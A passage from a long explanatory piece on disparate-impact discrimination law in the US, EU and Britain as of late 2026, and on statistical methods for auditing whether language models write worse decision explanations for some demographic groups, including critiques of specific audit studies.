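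*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) starts from the rule that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so, and the Office argues that disparate-impact liability creates this pressure. Almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, a point Heriot (2020) makes in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. An employer that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to monitor the racial results of its hiring and adjust its requirements to change them. In the Office's view, adjusting a requirement for that purpose discriminates against whoever loses by it.

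Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost such a claim. The Court did not decide whether effects liability was constitutional, but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to face that question.

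The Office does not conclude that section 703(k) is void. It proposes to read the section as a way of detecting hidden intent, so that an employer is liable only when the effects make intentional discrimination likely. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act this way even though Congress had amended that part to cover discriminatory results. The Office says that three limits are needed to keep Title VII constitutional:

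1. The employer needs to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that ordinary requirements, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are job related.
2. The claimant must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not. She has to allege facts that support this at the start of the case.
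3. The claimant must prove that an available alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under these limits, the New Jersey bank would probably defeat a claim about its letters to job applicants. Short letters are convenient, and the bank could argue that longer ones take more time to check.

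### The reply from defenders of the doctrine

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a direct response, with an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office has misdescribed the claim. Title VII does not require a workforce to match the racial make-up of the population, and an employer can keep a requirement that causes a disparity by showing that the job calls for it. They also say that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. In their view, Congress had the power to pass the provision, and it does not conflict with equal protection.

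An employer that uses a quota to offset a test's discriminatory effect can still lose a disparate impact claim over the test. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut used a written test that disproportionately excluded Black employees from promotion, then promoted enough of the Black employees who had passed to balance the final numbers. The Supreme Court held that the balanced result was no defence. A quota also exposes the employer to a disparate treatment claim, so replacing the test with one that measures ability to do the job protects it better.

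However, this does not fully answer the Office. Good evidence that a test predicts job performance is expensive, so a cautious employer might change the test simply because of its racial results, and *Ricci* shows that this happens. The two sides disagree partly about how often it happens, which neither has measured.

The Office's position is harder to reconcile with the text of section 703(k), which requires the employer to "demonstrate" its defence. The statute defines this as carrying the burden of proof, and a presumption that ordinary requirements are job related comes close to shifting that burden to the plaintiff. The Office's list of such requirements includes high school diplomas and aptitude tests, which the Supreme Court held Duke Power had used unlawfully in *Griggs*. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, given the company's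 segregated jobs and the timing of its tests, but the Court did not base its decision on that risk.

Kim and Johnson's reading seems to fit the statute better, but the Supreme Court may not adopt it. Three of the five justices in the *Inclusive Communities* majority have left, and *Callais* suggests that the present Court is willing to narrow a statute about results to avoid a constitutional problem. Both sides can also quote *Inclusive Communities*, because the Court upheld effects liability there but warned that it could become unconstitutional without safeguards. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case heading to the Supreme Court may affect employment law.

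The Office's opinion is limited to Title VII. A footnote excludes the age discrimination act because classifications by age are less suspect under the Constitution than classifications by race. The opinion therefore does not change the law on age claims by existing employees.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The Office also declared part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures unlawful. Four federal agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978 to show employers how to check whether a test or other selection method excludes a group, and how to prove that the method is valid for the job. The check uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The Office objects that the Guidelines require employers to produce elaborate studies, because it reads the statute as requiring only a reasonable explanation. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study alone.

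The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive part of the Guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's published timetable scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The separate plan to drop the record-keeping requirements was still a proposal and would have to go through public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines formally remain in place for private employers.

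The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has already removed the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* notes that the change has limited practical effect on private employers. On 28 October, the EEOC's commissioners also voted to rescind their 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately, as the EEOC announced the next day. That guidance had warned employers that blanket bans on people with criminal records could have an unlawful disparate impact.

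Withdrawing the Guidelines may hurt employers. Ogletree points out that it removes an accepted method of proving business necessity, while employers are still liable under the statute. Courts may keep using the same methods, since those methods are based on decades of research and case law. An employer that throws away its validation records could therefore lose the evidence it needs to prove business necessity.

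### Why individuals can still sue

An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Section 703(k) remains in force unless Congress repeals it or the Supreme Court strikes down or narrows it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when an agency's reading is reasonable. They may find the Office's arguments persuasive, but Epstein Becker Green reports that no court has yet considered the limits the Office proposes.

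The EEOC cannot block a private claim, even if it disagrees with the legal theory behind it. An employee or applicant first files a charge with the EEOC. If the agency does nothing for 180 days, she can request a notice of her right to sue, and she has 90 days after receiving it to go to court.

A rejected applicant who sues without the EEOC loses a good deal of practical help. The EEOC can investigate for free and demand records about thousands of other applicants. She usually gets such records only after a judge has decided that her complaint is plausible, which is harder to show if she has seen only her own rejection letter. An outside audit of the employer's model could help her show this if it tested the same model under similar conditions.

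Credit claims face an extra obstacle because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that follows an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. If the two lawsuits succeed in 2027 and a borrower then sues over an explanation from September 2026, the bank will say that it followed Regulation B as it stood at the time. She could answer that the regulation only disclaimed one theory of liability and did not instruct the bank to do anything, but this argument is uncertain. The women who applied to the New Jersey bank for car loans therefore have a weak federal impact claim for now, whatever the courts decide about the Act.

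Title VII has a similar defence for employers that rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC. The Office of Legal Counsel is a different body, so an employer cannot use its opinion for this defence. If the EEOC formally adopts the same three limits, employers may be able to rely on them.

### State laws that cover effects

State law fills some of these gaps. Epstein Becker Green gives a partial list of eight states whose general civil rights laws cover disparate impact. New York and New Jersey expanded their protection in December 2025, citing the executive order as a reason. Illinois and Maryland have passed bills to add the doctrine to their statutes. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already had it through legislation or court decisions. Several states also have separate laws on AI hiring tools.

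New Jersey made the change by issuing detailed rules under its Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public. The bank's customers could therefore bring impact claims over car loan explanations under state law, even though the Bureau has disclaimed them under federal law. They could complain to the state's Division on Civil Rights or go directly to a state court.

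A state's law may forbid unintended discriminatory effects in employment but not in lending. California's employment and housing law covers unintended effects, for example, but its Unruh Civil Rights Act, which governs how businesses treat customers, generally requires intentional discrimination. Even if a state appears on a list like Epstein Becker Green's, an auditor should check that its law covers unintended effects for the relevant sector and trait.

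### The European Union's four directives

EU law has no comparable dispute over whether effects count. Four directives forbid indirect discrimination, and the definition in the race equality directive recurs in the other three almost word for word. The directives differ in the traits and activities they cover:

- Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services available to the public, which include credit.
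- Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and occupation.
- Directive 2004/113 covers sex in the supply of goods and services, with exceptions for education and for the content of media and advertising.
- Directive 2006/54 covers sex in employment and occupation.

Directive 2000/78 has an exception that the other definitions lack. A rule that disadvantages disabled people might not count as indirect discrimination if national law requires the employer to remove the disadvantage through reasonable accommodation. A disabled applicant who received an unusable explanation might therefore have to argue about what the employer should have done for her individually.

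If the New Jersey bank had a branch in France, women or members of an ethnic minority who got worse explanations there could complain about its letters on both jobs and loans. Older or disabled people could use the directives to complain only about the letters on jobs. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap, but the member states have never agreed on it.

A newer consumer credit law, Directive 2023/2225, may help. It was due to apply from 20 November 2026 and forbids discriminatory conditions for granting credit on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability. It permits different conditions if objective criteria justify them. However, it does not cover mortgages or define indirect discrimination. A court might also decide that the ban does not cover a poor explanation after a refusal, because the explanation is not a condition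 for getting credit.

Claimants normally sue under the national laws that implement the directives, and these laws can go further. For example, Germany's equal treatment act covers age and disability in some standardised consumer contracts. Identifying the governing law in the EU therefore means checking the law of the country concerned as well as the directives.

### Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act

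Great Britain has a single statute for jobs and services. Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* has four conditions, which we can apply to a British version of the bank's letters:

1. The bank applies the practice to everyone, or would do so. Here it uses the same model for men and women.
2. The practice puts women at a particular disadvantage compared with men, or would do so.
3. It puts the individual claimant at that disadvantage, or would do so. A woman without a career break, who received a full explanation, would fail here.
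4. The bank cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages a group. In that case, Black and minority ethnic civil servants, and older ones, had lower pass rates on a promotion test, and nobody knew why. The ruling helps someone challenging a language model, because even the model's developer may not know why its explanations differ. The claimant still has to show that the practice itself causes the disadvantage.

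Section 19 covers all the protected characteristics except pregnancy and maternity. Since January 2024, section 19A has allowed someone who lacks the characteristic to bring a claim if they suffer substantially the same disadvantage. A man with a career break who received the same one-line explanation as the women could therefore try to sue alongside them. The idea comes from *CHEZ* (2015), in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to complain about an electricity company's treatment of her mostly Roma district.

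The Equality Act's protection has gaps in lending. Banks and insurers have a wide exception for age in financial services, but if they assess risk by age, they must use relevant information from a source it is reasonable to rely on. The provisions on services also leave out marriage and civil partnership, and do not protect under-18s from age discrimination. Northern Ireland has its own legislation, so the Act mostly does not apply there.

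### Finding the law for a particular case

The table below shows the law as of December 2026. "Yes" means that a claimant can win without proving intent, though the defendant can always try to justify the practice. More than one row may apply to the same explanation. The New Jersey bank's mortgage letters, for example, come under the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and state law.

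| Place and decision | Main law | Are effects enough? | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US jobs: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII, section 703(k) | Yes | Applicants and employees, after filing a charge with the EEOC, which no longer pursues these claims itself |
| US jobs: age 40 and over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, with an easier defence for the employer | Employees; two appeals courts exclude applicants |
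| US jobs: disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes | Applicants and employees, after filing a charge |
| US mortgages and housing | Fair Housing Act | Yes, within the limits set in *Inclusive Communities* | Borrowers, tenants and organisations that suffer harm |
| Other US credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; Regulation B has excluded effects since 21 July 2026 | Applicants, but lenders can plead reliance on Regulation B |
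| US organisations that receive federal money | Title VI | No, in private suits | Individuals, for intentional discrimination only |
| New Jersey jobs, housing and credit | Law Against Discrimination | Yes | Individuals, in court or through the Division on Civil Rights |
| Other US states | State civil rights laws | Yes in at least seven more states, but coverage varies by sector | Usually individuals and a state agency |
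| EU jobs | Directives 2000/43, 2000/78 and 2006/54 | Yes | Individuals, under national law |
| EU credit: race and sex | Directives 2000/43 and 2004/113 | Yes | Individuals, under national law |
| EU credit: age, disability, religion, sexual orientation | Directive 2023/2225 and national law | Uncertain; no equality directive applies | Depends on the country |
| British jobs | Equality Act, section 19 | Yes | Applicants and employees, in an employment tribunal |
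| British lending and other services | Equality Act, section 19 | Yes, but with a wide exception for age in financial services | Customers, in the county court or, in Scotland, the sheriff court |

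## Measuring whether explanations differ between groups

Most of these laws require a comparison between people or groups. Comparing Todd's letter with Latoya's is not enough, because a language model may write two quite different letters about the same person. An auditor needs many comparisons and an estimate of how much the letters would have differed regardless of group.

An audit has five steps:

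1. Build pairs of cases that match in everything except the protected trait.
2. Decide how the model will learn of the trait, for example from a name or a stated label.
3. Choose measures that correspond to something a person could lose.
4. Measure how much the texts differ when the group stays the same.
5. Test whether one group does worse, and correct for the number of tests.

The Veldanda and Van den Bulck studies both included most of these steps, but not the fourth. That omission matters much more for Veldanda's main result than for Van den Bulck's.

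### Earlier audits of attribution methods

Researchers compared the quality of explanations between groups before language models were used to write explanations. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, audited methods such as LIME, which explains a complex model's prediction about a person by fitting a simple model that imitates it on similar cases. They measured how often the two models agreed. When the complex model was a neural network predicting which American law students would pass the bar exam, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. But in six of their eight LIME tests, the gap was 2 points or less.

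Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, also checked whether explanations stayed the same after repeating the calculation or slightly changing the person's data, and counted how many inputs each explanation relied on. They found significant group differences in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. A gap on one measure often appeared without a gap on the others, so an auditor cannot rely on a single measure. They pointed out that some differences are harmless. If a model uses more inputs for one group, a faithful explanation for that group has to be more complicated.

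These audits compared lists of numbers. Prose explanations can also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and Veldanda set out to measure those differences.

### Building matched cases

Veldanda used 80 templates, 20 for each kind of decision. Each template produces two prompts that differ only in the person's name or description. The difference is race in 29 templates, gender in 21, age in 15, religion in 8, and a combination of traits in 7. He gave every pair of prompts to five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B), which produced 400 pairs of explanations.

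A name can signal more than race or sex. It may also suggest a person's age, class or nationality, and some names are rarer in the text that models learn from. An auditor who uses only Todd and Latoya can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of those two names. Collecting more letters about Latoya would show more precisely how the model treats that name, but would reveal little about how it treats Black women in general. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each combination of race and sex when cueing identity by name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which asked models whether to invest in start-ups, used 36 founders' names and calculated its uncertainty from the number of names, not the number of responses.

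The auditor could also state the person's race or sex outright. Young and Matthews, who tested both names and explicit labels, point out that developers train models to respond carefully to such labels, so a label may produce a more guarded answer than a name would. An auditor examining a particular employer should use whatever that employer's prompts normally contain.

The same goes for the model, its version and its settings. In Young and Matthews' study, the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across the set-ups they tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* adds that a provider may change a model without changing its name, and that auditors cannot tell from the outputs alone what has changed. Auditors should therefore record the date of every test and repeat the audit from time to time.

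### Turning explanations into numbers

Veldanda scored each explanation in eight ways. The last column shows the median difference in score between the two texts in a pair, regardless of which scored higher.

| Measure | How it works | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 13.5 |
| Elaboration | Number of distinct reasons, estimated by grouping sentences with similar meanings | 2 |
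| Sentiment | Positive and negative wording, from –1 to 1 | 0.078 |
| Hedging | Weighted count of cautious phrases per word | 0.0059 |
| Reading level | US school grade needed to follow the text | 1.3 |
| Word variety | Distinct words divided by all words | 0.027 |
| Specialist terms | Share of words on a list for that field | 0.0074 |
| Faithfulness proxy | How much the text changes when the outcome changes | 0.041 |

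The hedging score uses a list of phrases with weights. Words such as "unclear" and "insufficient" count 3, "might", "could" and "suggests" count 2, and "often" and "may" count 1. The formula is:

Hedging score = total weight of the hedging phrases ÷ number of words

Suppose a model writes, "The application suggests limited leadership experience, and it is unclear whether the candidate could manage a team of this size." This sentence has 20 words. "Suggests" adds 2, "unclear" adds 3 and "could" adds 2, so the score is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. If the model writes about another applicant, "The application shows limited leadership experience, so the candidate is not ready to manage a team of this size," the score is 0. The difference is 0.35, but it is hard to say who received the worse explanation, because the second is both harsher and clearer.

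The score is also sensitive to small changes in wording when a text is short. Latoya's ten-word line includes "appear to". Veldanda's list has "appears to" but not "appear to", so a literal count gives the line 0. If the list included "appear to", the line would score 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. That is about twenty times the average difference in the study, which was 0.0096, or roughly one extra "might" in 200 words.

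To calculate the faithfulness proxy, Veldanda asked the same model to explain the opposite outcome for the same person. Software then turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The proxy is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

Faithfulness proxy = 1 – cos(embedding of the explanation, embedding of the opposite explanation)

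This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds. The text explaining Todd's rejection has the embedding (3, 4), and a text explaining his acceptance has (4, 3). To find their similarity, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which are both 5. This gives (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. Todd's proxy is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04. If Latoya's two texts have the embeddings (3, 4) and (5, 0), their similarity is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 and her proxy is 0.4, so her explanation depends much more on the outcome than his does.

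That does not make her explanation more faithful. A model can write two very different explanations that are both false. In this experiment, the prompt had already fixed the outcome, so the model had made no decision that its text could describe, accurately or not. Veldanda calls the proxy a heuristic and notes that it would also show no gap if every explanation were equally generic.

### Why the headline result does not show a group difference

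Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Despite these tiny p-values, the test does not show that either group did worse, or even that group membership affected the results.

For each pair, Veldanda subtracted one score from the other, ignored the sign, and tested whether the typical result was greater than zero. The result can never be negative, and it is zero only when both texts have exactly the same score. Almost any collection of differently worded texts will therefore pass the test, including two sets of letters about the same man.

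If the scores differ within all 400 pairs, by any amount and in any direction, his test gives a p-value of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷. For sentiment, reading level and word variety, he reports 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ after a correction that increases p-values slightly. Both are about the smallest values the test can produce with 400 pairs, so the two texts had different scores in almost every pair.

Veldanda puts more weight on the effect sizes, which he calculates by dividing the average difference by its standard deviation. They range from 0.46 to 0.86 over all the pairs, and by convention 0.8 is large. But dropping the minus signs inflates these too. If the original differences were bell-shaped random noise around zero, with no group effect, this calculation would give about 1.3, which is higher than any effect size he reports, including those for single traits.

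Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved a more general version of this point in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Common measures of differences between groups overstate the true gap because they count random errors in both directions as disparity. The problem is worst when some groups are small. After Lum and colleagues corrected for this in a real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

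Veldanda may still be right that names affect explanations, but we can't tell from his main test because he has no figure for how much the explanations would differ between two people from the same group.

### Setting a noise baseline

An auditor can get that figure by running the same prompt again, rewording it without changing its meaning, or using another name from the same group, such as Greg instead of Todd.

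Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 invented medical cases ten times. Their main model's recommendations differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

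Veldanda set the temperature to 0, which makes a model output its most likely next word. This reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computers gave the same result every time a prompt was repeated, but a model hosted by a provider did not.

Even a perfectly repeatable model may change its answer after a trivial change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam questions. It changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence instead. They also revisited an earlier study of how models respond to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording, and none of the five involved gender.

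Their results also show that rerunning the prompt is not enough. Of 24 comparisons in the same data, 14 exceeded the model's random variation, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of rewording. The rewording should alter about as many words as the change under study, since models changed their answers more often when more words changed.

For explanations, the best baseline is probably a different name from the same group. It changes as little of the prompt as the real test does, and the main difference is that the group stays the same. The auditor would compare the average gap between Todd and Latoya with the gaps between Todd and Greg and between Latoya and Ebony. Qwen3 occasionally gives answers of fewer than ten words, which would suggest group bias only if they were more common for one group than for another.

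However, a gap no larger than the baseline does not prove that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why, using yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model recommends reconsidering Todd 50% of the time and Latoya 40% of the time. Two runs about Todd will disagree 50% of the time, and two runs about Latoya 48% of the time, an average of 49%. A run about Todd and a run about Latoya will disagree 50% of the time. Latoya is 10 percentage points less likely to get the recommendation, but disagreement rises by only one point, because the increase grows with the square of the difference in rates (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). An auditor will find the difference much more easily by counting how often each of them gets the recommendation.

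### Why the direction matters

That count records who did better, which a legal claim has to show. If ten women receive explanations 20 words longer than those given to the men they are paired with, and ten receive explanations 20 words shorter, the average absolute difference is 20 words and the average signed difference is zero. Of the two, only the signed difference can show that women as a group are worse off.

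Veldanda also reports signed differences, which look very different from his headline result. In this table, a positive number means the first group received more, and an asterisk marks the differences he reports as significant.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | –2.2 | +0.44 |
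| Older and younger people | 75 | –2.6 | –0.31 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | –14.2 | –1.55* |
| Combined traits | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

The racial difference in length is 2.2 words and not significant, even though race has the most pairs. Women received longer explanations than men, with more reasons in them. Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians, and their explanations had a reading level about half a school grade higher, which is also reported as significant. Their explanations were also shorter, but not significantly. Latoya's one-line explanation therefore illustrates what could go wrong, but it is not typical of how these models treated Black applicants or women.

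The significant results are weak. Veldanda reports 25 signed comparisons, of which one or two should fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, and he appears not to have corrected for this. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which he used for his main tests, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With 25 tests, the limits rise in steps of 0.002, from 0.002 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest, and every result up to the last one within its limit counts as significant. The difference in reasons between Muslims and Christians has a p-value of 0.032, which would pass only if at least 16 of the 25 p-values were 0.05 or lower. Only four are.

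The 40 religion pairs also come from just eight templates, each given to five models. If one template happens to produce a short answer about a Muslim applicant, it may do so with several models, so the pairs are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

Opposite effects can cancel out in a signed average. For example, a model might write less about women than about men when they apply for loans, but more when they apply for jobs. An auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance to test each kind of decision separately.

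A signed test can also find effects that other measures nearly miss. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, but making the subject female consistently lowered the model's score for "professor". An employer that ranks applicants by such scores could disadvantage women even if the model's yes-or-no answers changed little.

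### Tracing a difference to its source

Veldanda's paired people differ only in the trait, so the design cannot show what happens when groups also differ in their circumstances, as real groups do. Van den Bulck and colleagues used real records of German loan applicants from the 1970s, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary school students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people for whom their statistical model predicted a bad outcome. These people were therefore refused or, in the students' case, given remedial classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then each explained every decision.

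Each model wrote about each person under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's protected traits, withheld them, or disclosed them with one changed to a different value. The authors then made five kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | What it compares | Faithfulness findings | Coverage findings | Sentiment findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, with traits disclosed | 4 | 5 | 1 |
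| Indirect | Two groups, with traits withheld | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure | The same people, with traits disclosed and withheld | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Direct | The same people, with their real trait and a changed one | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Value | People from different groups who carry the same label | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | | 19 | 34 | 6 |

An "indirect" disparity here is a difference that remains when the language model is not told who belongs to which group, so it must come from other facts in people's files. The name is confusing for lawyers because such a disparity is not necessarily indirect discrimination in the legal sense.

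Unlike Veldanda, these authors could check each explanation against the SHAP numbers behind it. They used three measures of faithfulness, in which the main inputs are the three with the largest SHAP numbers:

- Value accuracy is the share of facts about the person that the text states correctly.
- Sign accuracy is the share of the main inputs that the text correctly presents as helping or hurting the person.
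- Rank accuracy is the share of the main inputs that the text puts in the right order of importance.

For one borrower, the three main inputs were the length of the loan, the balance of a current account and a credit history that counted in the borrower's favour. If a text gives all three facts correctly but presents the credit history as a drawback, its value accuracy is 100% and its sign accuracy is 67%. If it also swaps the first two inputs, only the third is in the right place, so its rank accuracy is 33%.

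These scores leave out anything the text does not mention. A text that states one fact correctly and nothing else has a value accuracy of 100%, and a text like Latoya's has no score at all. The authors therefore also measured sentiment and coverage (which of the person's details the text mentions).

The faithfulness gaps came mostly from facts that are more common in one group, such as the short work histories that GPT-4o mini misread. The gaps in coverage and sentiment came mostly from the group label. Unlike Veldanda's main test, the researchers' comparisons keep the direction of each difference, so random variation would not consistently favour one side. But the researchers ran each prompt only once and did not test harmless rewordings, so some of the differences between disclosing and withholding a trait might have appeared with any change to the prompt.

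### How many findings chance would produce

The 59 findings come from a large number of tests, possibly several thousand, because the authors tested many details separately for every dataset, model, trait and comparison. The paper does not give the total. The authors corrected for multiple tests only within small batches, of which there were about 800 by a rough count. Even if no real differences existed, up to 5% of the batches, or around 40, could produce a false finding.

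Some of the 59 findings also overlap. When Claude told law school applicants that their gender and race had played no role, the authors counted a mention of gender, a mention of race and a higher share of protected traits mentioned. This one behavior therefore produced three findings in each comparison where it appeared, so the total of 34 coverage findings overstates the number of distinct problems.

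Still, the main patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest ones recur across several comparisons, some have corrected p-values below 0.001, and the authors read the texts to find out what caused each gap. Isolated findings deserve less trust, especially those whose cause the authors list as "unclear". For a legal claim, it would be better to choose one or two measures in advance, such as whether the letter gives a specific reason, and test those.

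Small samples cause the opposite problem. The law school data had 50 people in each group. If about half of the texts mention something, a test comparing how often it appears in two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 28 percentage points. An employer could commission a small audit, find no significant difference and present this as proof of equal treatment.

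To support a claim of equal treatment, an auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the real one is smaller. Young and Matthews did this for ratings of patients' pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction, and they showed that every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Their results on opioids were less conclusive, and in their first study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, lists the smallest differences it could detect, such as about 0.06 of a rating point in hiring.

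### What the scores miss

Even a large and well-designed audit may measure the wrong thing. Neither Veldanda nor Van den Bulck and colleagues asked people to judge the explanations, and both acknowledge this limitation. Their scores are easy to calculate, but some are only loosely related to what an applicant needs.

Length is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because a long text can contain no useful information. Veldanda treats fewer specialist terms as a disadvantage, though many applicants would find an explanation with less jargon easier to use. The sentiment scores have similar problems. A polite but condescending letter could score well, and the word list that Van den Bulck and colleagues used, which was developed for product reviews, counts "risk" as negative. The explanations to German borrowers contained that word 2.4 times on average, mostly because the decision was about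 credit risk.

Equal scores therefore do not guarantee equally useful explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that each group should be equally able to understand and act on its explanations, and that equal attributions are necessary but not sufficient for this. Dai and colleagues likewise call studies with human participants a critical complement to their own measurements.

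An auditor could remove names and other signs of group membership from a sample of letters, then give the letters in random order to people who resemble the applicants. Each reader would say why the applicant was rejected and what the applicant could do about it, and the auditor would compare the answers with the real reasons. Readers could also say whether the letter would discourage them from applying again. This is slower and more expensive than counting words, but it comes closer to what courts ask, such as whether a reasonable person would feel disadvantaged or whether the applicant lost a chance that someone else received.

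## When the group label alone changes the text: disparate treatment

Suppose an auditor resubmits Latoya's application under Todd's name, then repeats the test with dozens of other names. The model keeps writing full paragraphs about the White men and single lines about the Black women, although only the names differ. This looks like disparate treatment. A claimant who can prove it does not need statistics about the effect on a whole group, and the employer cannot use business necessity as a defence. American agencies still enforce the ban on disparate treatment. Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises lenders to focus their compliance programmes on disparate treatment and proxies.

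A disparate treatment claim is difficult because American courts usually describe such treatment as intentional, and a language model has no motives. For the claim to succeed, changing the group label must also make the text worse, not just different.

### Matching audit comparisons to legal theories

The five comparisons that Van den Bulck and colleagues made correspond roughly to the two kinds of discrimination:

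| Comparison | What a difference suggests | Closest legal theory | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups get different texts | Either | It mixes the effects of the label and the file |
| Indirect | Facts in people's files cause the difference | Disparate impact | A fact may be so closely tied to the trait that using it is direct discrimination |
| Disclosure | Texts change once the model knows people's traits | Disparate treatment, if only one group's texts get worse | It compares people with themselves, not with another group, and hides all their traits at once |
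| Direct | The label itself changes the text | Disparate treatment | The text may change without getting worse |
| Value | Files cause the difference even when the labels match | Disparate impact | The model may treat a fact differently once it sees the label |

When the researchers labelled men as women, Claude mentioned their undergraduate grades in 13% of law school letters, compared with 54% for actual women. This gap came from the files rather than the group label. Models tended to mention grades when they were good, and more of the women had good grades.

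If a model penalises career breaks for women but not for men, that is disparate treatment in law. It looks like disparate impact when everyone in the comparison is labelled "woman", because the people with career breaks do worse. The employer in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971) refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men who had them, and the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women and another for men. An auditor can detect the model's disparate treatment by relabelling the people with career breaks as men and checking whether their texts improve.

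*What's in a Name?* (2024), which audited language models by changing names, argues that such tests do not measure disparate treatment. They measure the effect of the name, which correlates with race but is not race, so any disparity might be disparate impact instead.

That warning is fair as a point about evidence, since a single name can also suggest class or age. But if the pattern holds across many names from each group, race is the most plausible explanation. The warning is probably too cautious as a statement of law. An employer who throws away Latoya's application because her name sounds Black has treated her worse because of her race. In *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a chief executive who insisted on calling an Arab employee "Manny" instead of Mamdouh, and observed that names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity.

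### Whether the relabelled texts are worse

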